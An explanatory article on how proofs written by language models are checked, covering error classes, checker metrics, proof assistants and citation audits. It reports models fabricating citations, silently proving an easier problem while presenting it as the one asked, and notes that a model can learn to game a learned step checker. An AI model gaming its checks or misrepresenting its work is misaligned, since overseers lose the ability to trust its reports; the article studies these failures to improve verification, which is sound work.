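# Which errors in proofs written by language models are hardest to catch

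## How proofs written by language models are checked

A mathematical proof is an argument showing that a statement must be true. Its premises are the conditions the problem gives, the definitions of its terms, and theorems that others have already proved. Each step derives something new from the premises or from earlier steps, and the last step yields the conclusion. Longer proofs usually include lemmas, which are smaller results that the author proves first and then uses. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, now write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, sometimes over many pages. A checker is the person, language model, or program that decides whether to accept such a proof.

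*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a very short proof in which every line is marked with its origin. Line 1 assumes a proposition A, and line 2 assumes another proposition, B. Line 3 repeats A, citing line 1, and line 4 concludes that if B holds, so does A. A reader checks the proof by asking whether each line follows from the lines it depends on. Hardly any mathematicians write proofs this way. Authors skip what a colleague could fill in and cite the literature for the rest, so the checker of an ordinary proof must also judge how much the author may leave out.

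Checkers must also make sure that a proof's lemmas together establish the result. One problem in First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, concerns trees (networks without loops) whose points carry whole-number weights. The task is to prove that some point is "irreducible", meaning that it cannot be split into two parts in a particular way. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes an outline of the human solution. One lemma shows that if a certain point is reducible, then one of two things must hold. A corollary rules out one of them. Another lemma rules out the other, unless the tree has an end point of weight one, which is itself irreducible. A checker could confirm all three results and would still need to check that the two cases cover every possibility and that the lemmas fit together.

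### Right answers and valid proofs

A correct final answer does not show that the reasoning behind it is valid. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the same method turns 36/63 into 3/3, which is wrong. Many research problems don't even have a final answer to check, because the question already states it ("prove that the smallest possible value is such-and-such") and only the argument is missing.

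In mid-2025, how often models reached the right answer through faulty reasoning depended heavily on the model and the test. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Grok 3 mini, a model from xAI, found the right answer to 71.5% of a set of inequality problems, but only 6.0% of its solutions also passed a check of their steps. OpenAI's o1 fell from 62.5% to 8.0%. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had human judges read solutions to competition problems and found smaller gaps. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its accuracy when the judges also required a valid proof. OpenAI's o3, whose final answers were about as good, lost almost 30%, and only 59.5% of its answers came with a correct proof. The two papers used different problems and graders, so the sizes of their gaps are not directly comparable. The contrast between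 Gemini and o3 is more informative, because the two models were about equally accurate on final answers but wrote proofs of quite different quality.

Newer models still do better on final answers than on complete proofs. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), a test of research-level proofs that its makers have since extended to later models, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.4 75% on final answers and an estimated 49% on complete proofs, although the two figures cover somewhat different sets of questions. Across the questions that had both, the correlation between answer scores and human experts' grades for the proofs was 0.51, so answer scores are a fair guide to a model's general ability but a poor guide to whether any one proof is correct. The gap may be narrowing for the best and largest models, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal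 Formalism* (2026), whereas earlier work found that it grew with model size.

Work on judging answers versus judging steps began with school arithmetic. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI had a model write 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They used those marks to train a second model, the verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct. At test time the verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem, and the top-ranked one became the answer. This worked well, but some training solutions reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, and the verifier was trained on these as if they were sound. Results also got worse when the verifier ranked more than about 400 solutions, apparently because a set that large contains wrong solutions that the verifier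 rates highly.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of training directly. A model that learned from final answers alone got 23.5% of the answers wrong, and one that learned to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong. The models differed more in their rates of "trace errors", where the final answer is right but at least one step is wrong. Among correct answers, the rate was 19.8% for the first model and 11.4% for the second. These rates are noisy. The 19.8% estimate drops to 7.9% if both human raters had to see the error and rises to 31.7% if one was enough.

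In 2023 Lightman and colleagues released 800,000 human labels on individual solution steps. According to *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026), they showed that feedback on each step is clearly better than feedback on the final answer for training a model to score mathematical reasoning. A model trained to score each step of a solution is now called a process reward model. Human labels are expensive, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes how researchers first automated the labelling and more recently began to train step checkers with formal verification tools. The early results came from models and problems that were elementary by the standards of 2026, but the distinction between feedback on steps and feedback on final answers is still used.

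### Ways of checking

Mathematics journals mostly rely on whole-answer review, in which the checker reads the complete proof and gives one verdict or grade. First Proof followed the journals in its second round, in June 2026. Two or three expert referees read each solution, and the editors chose one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject. A revision was minor if the referee was sure that a competent mathematician could repair the gap and that nobody would need to check the repair. IMProofBench instead uses a scale from 0 to 3, and the Open Proof Corpus labels each proof correct or incorrect.

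Researchers measure every other checker against expert graders, who are good but imperfect. In a small reliability study by Schmitt and colleagues, graders gave the same proof exactly the same score 56.2% of the time and came within one point 89.6% of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues allowed only two verdicts, and their judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that two of them had graded. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each errs independently with probability *p*, then (1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904, which gives *p* of about 5%. But the independence is doubtful, because a well-concealed error can fool both judges, and the formula then counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Competent judges do overlook errors, since most of the disagreements arose because one judge had missed one.

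Language models now do much of this reviewing, and their instructions vary. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds: an open-ended request with few rules, a strict one that told the model to go step by step, and a grading rubric. In each case the model had to give a single label, correct or incorrect, so all three count as whole-answer review, even the step-by-step one.

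A step-level checker judges each step of a proof separately and reports which steps fail, so the author learns where to look. A process reward model scores each step, and a critic model, which is a language model that evaluates the reasoning, can give its judgments in words. Human labellers often don't judge every step separately. Uesato and colleagues asked theirs to mark only the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something false or that the author would have to undo to reach the solution. They then counted every step before it as correct and every step from there on as incorrect. Such a label indicates whether everything so far is right, which is slightly different from whether this step follows from the last.

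Some steps need little judgement to check. A program can redo a calculation, and a search can show whether a cited paper exists. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator because arithmetic mistakes were so common, though they used it to prevent mistakes rather than to find them afterwards. *Thinking Costs Tokens* describes a checker for questions about company finances that validates the intermediate arithmetic and the origin of each citation without access to the correct answers. Citations are harder to check than calculations, because confirming that a paper contains the claimed theorem means reading it. Three of the systems in First Proof's second round were harnesses, software that calls a language model repeatedly to plan, write and check. The harnesses tried to check citations, but Abouzaid and colleagues still report many failures, including solutions that cited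 papers for results the papers do not contain.

Recalculation also has the advantage of being a programmatic check. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* distinguishes programmatic checks, where fixed rules determine whether a step is right, from learned checks, where a model predicts whether it is. A process reward model is a learned check, so another model can learn to game it.

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The best known is Lean. Someone, now often a language model, must write the statement and every step of the argument in that language, and the program accepts the proof only if each step follows by the rules of its logic. Because checking is automatic, a model can write an attempt, have Lean check it, and try again. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) tests this loop on open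 problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) gives an AI system credit for one of its 68 open problems only if the system proves or disproves the conjecture in Lean.

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. This mattered in practice in October 2026, when OpenAI released 372 results on open problems in a single day. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results and noted that nobody had yet confirmed that their formal statements matched the original problems. Readers had to check the other 58% in other ways. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

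### Measuring a checker

Suppose a checker reads 20 proofs, 10 sound and 10 with one error each. It rejects 7 of the flawed proofs and 2 of the sound ones.

| | Checker rejects | Checker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 flawed proofs | 7 | 3 missed errors |
| 10 sound proofs | 2 false alarms | 8 |

A missed error is a flaw that the checker accepts, and a false alarm is a correct step or proof that it rejects. Recall is the share of real errors that the checker flags, here 7 out of 10, or 70%. Precision is the share of its flags that mark real errors, here 7 out of 9, or about 78%. Neither is very useful alone, since a checker that rejects everything has perfect recall. Naik and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound proofs accepted (80% in the example) and the share of flawed proofs rejected (70%). The checker in the example scores 75%, while one that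 rejects everything would score 50%.

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are best avoided here because researchers have used both for the same kind of error. Cobbe and colleagues use "false positive" for a flawed solution that passes as correct, while Naik and colleagues use "false negative" for accepting a flawed proof.

Someone deciding whether to rely on a proof most needs to know what share of the accepted proofs are flawed. In the example, the checker accepts 11 proofs, of which 3 (27%) are flawed. Suppose the problems are harder, and the same checker receives 90 flawed proofs and 10 sound ones. At the same rates, it accepts 27 flawed proofs and 8 sound ones, so 77% of the accepted proofs are flawed. Something like this is a realistic worry because failed attempts by models are seldom labelled as failures. Among more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, Dekoninck and colleagues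 found only 114 containing a statement that the model could not solve the problem.

A checker can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason, objecting to a sound step and missing the real error. If only verdicts are counted, this counts as a success. In part of their work, Naik and colleagues guarded against this by having a model compare the checker's objection with an earlier description of the actual error.

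### Research problems without an answer key

School and competition problems come with solutions that a grader can consult, but new research does not. The First Proof project therefore uses research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed the first ten in February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted until the deadline passed. Expert referees have graded the later rounds, and in October 2026 the best system solved nine of ten problems, according to First Proof (2026).

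Even with a human solution in hand, grading is slow, because a model may have found a different proof. In an account from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived the project, named "how hard it is to check these solutions" as a main finding of the second round. Part of the difficulty is where the errors are. The referees often saw solutions with meticulous detail in the routine parts and only a brief treatment of the hardest step. Schmitt and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which a typical failed proof contains a single wrong claim or convenient assumption, stated with confidence, perhaps as a "well-known result".

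A checker's overall recall doesn't show which kinds of error it misses. A checker with 70% recall might find 70% of the errors of every kind, or it might find every arithmetic slip and miss every unstated premise. In the second case, running the same checker again would add little.

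## The classes of error, with an example of each

Researchers have not agreed on how to classify errors in proofs, but eight classes cover most of the errors they describe. All eight can be shown with one statement from school algebra: if a and b are nonzero real numbers of the same sign, then a/b + b/a ≥ 2.

A short, sound proof starts from (a − b)² ≥ 0, which holds because the square of a real number is never negative. Expanding the square and adding 2ab to both sides gives a² + b² ≥ 2ab. Because a and b have the same sign, ab is positive, so dividing both sides by ab preserves the inequality and gives a/b + b/a ≥ 2.

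### Eight faulty proofs of one inequality

An arithmetic slip is a mistake in a numerical or algebraic calculation. Suppose a model is proving that a/b + b/a ≥ 2 for positive a and b, and it expands (a − b)² as a² − ab + b². The rest of the argument then yields only a/b + b/a ≥ 1, and most readers will notice that this falls short of the claim. If the model instead writes a² − 3ab + b², the argument yields a/b + b/a ≥ 3, "and therefore certainly at least 2". This slip is easier to miss because the proof ends with the expected result, even though the bound of 3 is false (when a = b, the sum is exactly 2).

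Circular reasoning uses the conclusion, or something equivalent to it, as a premise. For example, a proof that a/b + b/a ≥ 2 for positive a and b might read, "Every positive x satisfies x + 1/x ≥ 2. Put x = a/b." Both sentences are correct, but the first is just the original claim with b set to 1, so it needs proof as much as the claim does. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a case from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asked to prove that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, Gemini started from the "axiom" that a straight line is the shortest path between two points, which in many formal treatments of geometry is a consequence of that inequality.

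Working backwards, which means starting from the claim and deriving something true, is a milder form of circularity. For example, a proof that a/b + b/a ≥ 2 for positive a and b might start from that inequality, multiply by ab and end at (a − b)² ≥ 0. Every step here also works in reverse, so writing the lines in the opposite order fixes the proof. Some steps can't be reversed, and then a true conclusion doesn't prove the claim. Squaring both sides of the false equation −1 = 1, for instance, gives the true equation 1 = 1.

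A fabricated citation refers to a source or theorem that does not exist, or to a real source that does not contain the claim. For example, a proof might include the line "By Harmon's ratio lemma, a/b + b/a ≥ 2 + (a − b)²/(a² + b²) whenever a and b have the same sign, and the last term is never negative." Harmon and the lemma are invented for this example. The inequality is true, so it has no counterexample, and a checker can discover the fabrication only by looking for the lemma.

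A misapplied theorem is a real theorem used where its conditions do not hold or have not been shown to hold. For example, *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* states the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means for nonnegative numbers. For two numbers, it is (x + y)/2 ≥ √(xy). A proof that a/b + b/a ≥ 2 when a and b have the same sign can apply it to a/b and b/a, whose product is 1, and reach the claim in one line. If the proof doesn't explain why a/b is nonnegative, a short clause repairs it. Applying the inequality to a and b is a worse error because they may both be negative. This gives (a + b)/2 ≥ √(ab), and squaring both sides leads to a² + b² ≥ 2ab and so to the claim, but the first inequality is false for a = b = −1, where it becomes −1 ≥ 1.

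A hidden premise is a claim that the proof depends on but that the problem does not supply and the author neither proves nor cites. It is explicit if the author asserts it as known, as in "It is well known that we may take a and b to be positive." This is true because changing both signs leaves a/b and b/a unchanged, but the reader has to work that out. A hidden premise is implicit if the author never states it. For example, "Dividing a² + b² ≥ 2ab by ab gives a/b + b/a ≥ 2" depends on ab being positive, but the author never states this.

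A model changes the problem when it proves a different, usually easier, statement and presents the result as a proof of the one asked. For example, the claim may cover negative numbers as well as positive ones, while the proof begins "Let a and b be positive" and covers only that case. Every step is sound, so a reader can find the gap only by comparing the proof with the original claim and noticing that pairs such as −1 and −2 are missing. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) reports that in First Proof's first round, some AI answers to a question about one family of polynomials silently switched to a related family for which the result was already known.

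A logical leap is a step whose conclusion does not follow from what the author has stated. The step "(a − b)² ≥ 0, so a/b + b/a ≥ 2" is a small leap that most mathematicians would fill in within seconds. A much larger leap goes from examples to a general rule, such as concluding that a/b + b/a is never below 2 because the pairs (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3) give 2, 2.5 and about 3.33.

The last class is the local-to-global gap, in which each part of a proof is correct but nothing shows that the parts fit together. For example, a proof might fix b and treat the sum as a function of a. The derivative, 1/b − b/a², is zero at a = b, and the second derivative there is 2/b², which is positive. The sum therefore has a local minimum of 2 at a = b and stays at or above 2 for a close to b. Since this works for every b, the proof concludes that the claim holds for every pair. But the calculations cover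 only pairs in which a is close to b, not a pair such as a = 1 and b = 100. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's example is a geometry problem from First Proof. The AI correctly showed how to smooth a surface near each of its corners, but never checked that the smoothings agree where the neighbourhoods overlap.

### Fatal and recoverable errors

A fatal error destroys the proof, while a recoverable one can be fixed with a small correction. The wording of a step doesn't determine which kind of error it contains. In the earlier example, "Dividing a² + b² ≥ 2ab by ab gives a/b + b/a ≥ 2", the error is recoverable if a and b have the same sign, because the author has only left out "since ab is positive".

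If "same sign" is dropped from the claim and the proof stays word for word the same, the error is fatal. With a = 1 and b = −1 the sum is −2, so the new claim is false and no correction can repair the proof. Dividing by a negative ab reverses the inequality, which gives only a/b + b/a ≤ 2. A checker who reads only the sentence that divides by ab cannot tell whether it is harmless or fatal without going back to the conditions in the problem.

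Some cases fall in between. For example, the absolute value of a/b + b/a is at least 2 for all nonzero real numbers a and b. A proof that divides by ab without considering its sign covers only the case where ab is positive. The negative case needs its own argument, starting from (a + b)² ≥ 0. One grader might call adding that argument a small correction, and another might say that half the proof is missing.

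Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, had experts mark both kinds of error in proofs by language models, on problems from undergraduate courses up to doctoral qualifying exams. One of the annotated proofs tries to show that the circle is the shortest closed curve around a given area. Step 5 mixes two sign conventions, which is a recoverable error. The fatal error is in step 9, which concludes that the circle is the shortest curve when the proof has shown only that a shortest curve, if there is one, must be a circle, and has never shown that one exists.

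These experts read the whole proof and recorded every recoverable error up to the first fatal one. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) stopped at the first error of any kind when it sorted the mistakes of eleven models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Kong and colleagues object that model-written proofs often contain minor slips before the flaw that matters, so counting only first errors gives too much weight to trivial ones.

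When they test a checker, they treat a proof as correct only if the experts found no error of either kind. So if a checker accepts a proof with one harmless slip, they count that as a missed error, even if a journal referee would have accepted the proof too.

### How published schemes sort the same errors

Guo and colleagues use ten named failure modes, plus a class for everything else. The eight classes above have no counterpart for some of these modes, such as "wrong division", which means splitting a proof into cases that overlap or leave something out, and "boundary neglect", which means ignoring endpoints and other edge cases. Kong and colleagues also use ten types, in four groups: errors of strategy, assumption, reasoning and structure. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee use only four modes, drawn from mathematicians' comments on the AI answers to First Proof's first ten problems.

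The table gives the nearest label in each scheme. Some of the matches are a matter of judgement.

| Class | Guo and colleagues | Kong and colleagues | Banerjee and Bhattacharjee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | Hidden assumption, or vague argument | Unjustified assumption, or logical leap | Premise smuggling |
| Misapplied theorem | Hidden assumption | Theorem misapplication | Premise smuggling |
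| Logical leap | Vague argument, or incomplete proof | Unjustified logical leap | Premise smuggling, if the proof rests on it |
| Fabricated citation | No class | No class | Citation fabrication |
| Arithmetic slip | Logic violation | Computational error | No class |
| Circular reasoning | Circular reasoning | Circular reasoning | No class |
| Changed problem | Transformation error | Problem misinterpretation | Silent reformulation |
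| Local-to-global gap | Incomplete proof | Incomplete argument, or logical leap | Compatibility gap |

The schemes differ most over hidden premises, misapplied theorems and logical leaps. For example, a proof might apply the inequality of means without checking signs. Kong and colleagues would classify this as theorem misapplication, a type within their group of assumption errors. Guo and colleagues would classify it as a hidden assumption, which they define as applying theorems or operations without establishing their conditions. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee would call it implicit premise smuggling. A count of "hidden premises" therefore includes misapplied theorems in the last two schemes but not in the first.

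Suppose a proof contains the line "(a − b)² ≥ 0, so clearly a/b + b/a ≥ 2". Kong and colleagues would class this as a logical leap, a type of reasoning error, because their definition includes unsupported uses of "clearly". Guo and colleagues would call it a vague argument. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call an important claim asserted without proof a smuggled premise, and their audit software searches for "clearly", among other phrases. Kong and colleagues found that checkers miss many logical leaps and hardly any assumption errors, but some of those leaps would count as smuggled premises in another scheme.

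Other schemes classify errors differently. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) counts an unusual result used without a citation as a "logical error" and an extra assumption slipped into the proof as a "hallucination error". The first could be an explicit hidden premise and the second an implicit one. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct olympiad proofs and matched them to the points a marking scheme would deduct. Their examples include imprecise notation and unjustified uses of lemmas, and an unjustified use of a lemma could be a misapplied theorem or a hidden premise.

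The word "citation" also causes confusion, because it can mean a reference to an earlier step in the proof or to a published source. Kong and colleagues use "citation error" for a wrong reference inside the proof, as when step 5 credits step 4 with an equality that came from steps 2 and 3. They have no type for an invented paper. Petrov and colleagues described non-existent citations as one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's most frequent mistakes, but their four classes (logic, assumption, creativity, and algebra or arithmetic) have no obvious place for them. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee have a class for fabrication, but it also includes an appeal to a "standard" existence result that has never held. If the proof gives no source for such a result, the appeal fits their definition of premise smuggling just as well.

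Percentages from different schemes are not directly comparable. Kong and colleagues give each failed proof a single error type, so their shares add up to 100%, whereas Guo and colleagues allow several labels per proof.

### The RFMDataset study

Guo and colleagues, who released a first version of their paper in 2025, collected 200 proof problems: 52 from middle school, 88 from high school and 60 from university courses. They named the collection RFMDataset, short for "reveal failure modes". Ten models, most of them from the first half of 2025, each wrote one proof per problem. A May 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged all 2,000 proofs. For each proof it answered yes or no to every failure mode and gave an overall verdict, and its instructions required it to fail any proof with at least one yes. (The answer form printed in the paper lists "vague argument" twice and omits "incomplete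 proof". This may be only a misprint, since incomplete proof turned out to be the commonest label.)

Pass rates ranged from 14% for OpenAI's o1 and the original DeepSeek-R1 to 59.5% for a June preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 1,400 proofs failed. Guo and colleagues later repeated the judging with GPT-5. The table covers some of the labels and shows how often each judge attached them to a failed proof, averaged over the ten models.

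| Label | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete proof | 54% | 74% |
| Logic violation | 44% | 48% |
| Vague argument | 32% | 64% |
| Hidden assumption | 28% | 65% |
| Circular reasoning | 5% | 3% |
| Transformation error | 3% | 11% |

The same four labels are the most common under both judges, and Guo and colleagues describe the two distributions as highly consistent. That seems generous, given that hidden assumptions rise from 28% under Gemini to 65% under GPT-5. Part of the difference comes from GPT-5 using more labels. Adding up the averages for all the modes gives about 3.2 labels per failed proof for GPT-5, against 2.0 for Gemini.

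The gap is widest for Gemini's own proofs. The May preview found a vague argument in 5% of the failed proofs it had written, while GPT-5 found one in 66% of them. Guo and colleagues suggest that Gemini's low rates of vague arguments and logic violations may help explain its high pass rate. But the low rate of vague arguments could just as well come from Gemini judging its own style of writing.

The share of failed proofs that Gemini labelled incomplete rose from 34% on the easiest of four difficulty levels to 60% on the hardest, but the share with hidden assumptions stayed between 22% and 31% across the levels. Warning the models in advance helped little. Guo and colleagues told three of them to check each step, to avoid words like "obvious" and prove any advanced theorem they used, or to do both. The best of these instructions raised the pass rate of ByteDance's Doubao from 24.5% to 29%,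 that of OpenAI's o4-mini from 21% to 24.5%, and that of a newer DeepSeek-R1 from 37% to 37.5%. With 200 problems and one attempt at each, gains of this size could easily be chance.

Six authors graded 240 of the proofs by hand and compared their verdicts with Gemini's. The Matthews correlation coefficient (0 for agreement no better than chance, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.88 overall, ranging from 0.72 on the original DeepSeek-R1's proofs to 0.91 on o4-mini's. This is good agreement, but the comparison covered only pass or fail, so it doesn't measure how often Gemini chose the right failure mode.

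Most of the disagreements arose because Gemini was too strict. One problem was to prove the rule for divisibility by 11, and its text listed rules for adding and subtracting remainders. DeepSeek-R1's proof also multiplied remainders, which is standard, but Gemini failed it as incomplete because the problem had not listed that rule. Guo and colleagues consider this a misjudgement. Kong and colleagues try to avoid such disputes by telling the models what they may assume. Their rule of thumb is that a theorem is allowed if it has a name and is famous enough to have a Wikipedia page. Without such a rule, two careful checkers can disagree about whether a proof has a hidden premise.

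The worked cases in the appendix to Guo and colleagues' paper suggest that the error labels are less reliable than the verdicts. In one problem, x₁ and x₂ are whole numbers with x₁ < x₂ < −b/2. The proof claims that x₁ + x₂ ≤ −b − 1 because x₁ and x₂ are whole. That reason works only if b is also whole, which the problem does not say, so the proof has a hidden premise. The claim still holds without that premise, because x₁ ≤ x₂ − 1 makes the sum at most 2x₂ − 1, which is less than −b − 1. But the published labels are "logic violation" and "transformation error", and the accompanying counterexample takes x₁ = x₂ = 3, which the problem rules out.

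In another case, about two functions f and g, the proof considers each number x in turn and distinguishes g(x) ≤ x from g(x) > x. One label is "wrong division", on the grounds that a function can lie above x in some places and below it in others, but splitting separately for each x already allows for that. The actual error comes later, when the proof asserts without justification that f(x) + g(x) is at least 1. A second label, "incomplete proof", comes closer to it. Both proofs contain errors, so comparing only the verdicts would not reveal that the labels were wrong.

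*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a separate automatic judge for each of four flaws and compares each judge with human labels on a small development set. The judges matched the human labels 96% of the time for logical gaps and for unjustified rounding, 91% for generalising from examples, but only 71% for arithmetic. Across 29 models, they found logical gaps in 85.0% of solutions, generalising from examples in 59.7%, unjustified rounding in 26.9% and miscalculations in 6.8%.

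## The case for outside checks: recomputing arithmetic and looking up citations

Arithmetic slips and fabricated citations differ from the other six classes because they can be settled by checks outside the proof. A program can recompute a calculation, which has only one correct result, and a search can establish whether a cited paper exists. Supporters of outside checks conclude that these classes are easy and that software should handle them, so that people and language models can concentrate on the reasoning. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 2.5 million papers for invented references. They call citation verification "among the easiest hallucination detection problems", since references are separate items and the databases for looking them up already exist.

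Checking a proof with a calculator or a library catalogue is also independent of the model that wrote it. A language model reviewing the proof may miss the same errors as the writer, and may even treat the same nonexistent lemma as real.

### Recalculation

A checker that recalculates picks out each explicit formula in the proof, translates it into code and runs the code. One example is the slip from the previous section, (a − b)² = a² − 3ab + b². A computer algebra system (software that manipulates formulas exactly) expands both sides and subtracts one from the other. The difference is ab rather than zero, so the equation is false. A simpler program can try numbers. With a = b = 1, the left side is 0 and the right side is −1.

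Trying numbers is a very reliable way to check equations between polynomials. If such an equation in one variable is false, the difference between its sides is a nonzero polynomial of some degree d, which is zero for at most d values of the variable. If that degree is 10, a program that tries a random whole number between one and a million has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing the error. Inequalities are harder to check this way, because a pair of numbers that violates an inequality refutes it, but no number of pairs that satisfy it can prove it.

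The weak point in recomputing arithmetic is translating the formulas into code, particularly when a language model does it. If the model corrects an error while copying a formula, the program verifies an equation that the proof doesn't contain.

Miscalculation was once a main failure of language models, common enough in 2021 that Cobbe and colleagues gave theirs a calculator. By 2025 it was a minor problem next to faulty reasoning. In the inequality study described above, only 6.8% of solutions contained a miscalculation, far fewer than had logical gaps. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes seven recurring failures of leading models on research-level proofs, and miscalculation is not among them.

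These results aren't directly comparable because the problems and methods differ, and the arithmetic judge in the 2025 study was the least reliable of the four judges. But easier tests can't explain the decline, because the problems became much harder over those five years and harder proofs usually involve more calculation.

Some systems now check their work with outside tools while they write. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia uses computational tools to check complex expressions and searches for known lemmas. Google DeepMind (2026) credits search and browsing with preventing false citations and computational inaccuracies, though it is describing its own product.

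Language models still make mistakes in long symbolic calculations. Question 4 in First Proof's first round concerns a quantity Φ that measures how closely the roots of a polynomial crowd together. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro asserted that Φ can be calculated from the "residues" of a certain function at the roots. (The residue at a root λ is the coefficient of 1/(x − λ) when the function is expanded around λ.) Abouzaid and colleagues say this is wrong, and a short calculation confirms it. For x(x − 1), whose roots are 0 and 1, Φ is 2. The function is −1/x² − 1/(x − 1)², which has no 1/x term around 0 and no 1/(x − 1) term around 1. Both residues are therefore zero, so they give no information about Φ. A computer algebra system would find this error in seconds, but recalculation would not have repaired the attempt's deeper faults.

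Constants in estimates are harder to recompute. Mathematicians often prove that one quantity is at most C times another, where C is a fixed number that they never specify. A program then has no value to check, and a slip can hide in a C that is not really fixed. Changing the scale sometimes exposes it. In First Proof's second round, a solution to a geometry problem by Momus, a harness from Princeton, stated two false inequalities on its first page. A referee noticed that enlarging the lengths R and S by a factor c multiplies the left sides by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵. If both sides are positive, a very large or very small c then breaks the inequality, whatever the constant. (The developers of Momus report technical faults that corrupted parts of the run, so the example may not be typical of the system.)

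### Three questions about a citation

A citation supports a proof only if the source exists, it contains the cited theorem, and the theorem's conditions hold where the proof uses it. Each of these is harder to check than the one before.

Question 5 of First Proof's first round produced failures of all three kinds. Andrew Blumberg contributed the question, which comes from a branch of topology that studies objects with symmetries. The solver must define a "slice filtration", a way of sorting these objects into layers, and prove a test for how far up the layers an object lies. In February 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues gave the question to Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The best answers stated the definition and the test essentially correctly. Their proofs followed the outline of an earlier paper by Hill and Yarnall, but some details were sketchy or garbled.

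Other runs did much worse. One invented a paper and credited the result to it, which a search for the title could expose. Others cited nonexistent lemmas from Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, who have published on the subject, so a checker would have to open their work and look for the lemma. Some runs also misstated which objects the tom Dieck splitting, a real theorem, applies to. A checker who finds the theorem must still compare its conditions with the objects in the proof.

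### Does the source exist?

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built a very simple citation checker and ran it on eight new proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for three of the First Proof questions. A language model lists the references in a proof, and a program searches for each one on arXiv, the server where many mathematicians post papers before publication. The program accepts a reference if an author's surname appears in the top three results or if the title shares at least half its words with one of them, and otherwise marks it for a person to check. It accepted 16 of the 22 references and marked the other six, five of which came from Question 5. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee could not confirm that any of the 22 was invented.

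Their matching rule is deliberately lenient. It accepted a reference that gave Ravenel's initials as J. H. instead of D. C., and it would also accept an invented title attributed to Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel if the search returned any real paper by one of them. Models may well invent references of this sort. Zhao and colleagues found that when an invented reference names real researchers, those researchers have on average 68.8% more publications than the researchers named in comparable real references.

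Several audits in 2026 looked for invented references in papers that researchers had submitted under their own names. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references that GPTZero, an AI detection company, found in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They came from 53 of the 4,841 papers scanned, or about 1%, and each paper had passed three to five expert reviewers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the latest one, EMNLP 2025. The invented references probably got through more because reviewers seldom look references up than because doing so is hard.

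Zhao and colleagues audited 111 million references from four collections of papers. A program searched for each title in a large index and matched 95.1% of them. After they removed non-academic items and repaired badly extracted titles, 1.54% remained unmatched, and they searched for those on Google Scholar. Some real references never match, so they measured how far the unmatched rate had risen above its level before language models came into wide use, rather than counting every unmatched reference as invented. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science and law. They estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, whose job does not include auditing reference lists.

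None of these rates is specific to mathematical proofs. Zhao and colleagues found much higher rates in computer science and the social sciences than in other fields, and they warn that their method may fail to match real references in heavily mathematical papers.

Existence checks also have blind spots of their own:

- A real title can carry false authors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, gives an example with the right title and venue and entirely wrong authors. A search by title alone would accept it.
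- Invented papers can acquire database entries. The Google Scholar step used by Zhao and colleagues accepts a title if several papers consistently cite it, and they found a growing number of entries with no real publication behind them.
- The checker may fail to read the references at all. The first version of the audit in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) extracted no citations from 16 of its 50 papers. Three of those 16 contained nine of the 13 references that the later version judged to be fabricated.

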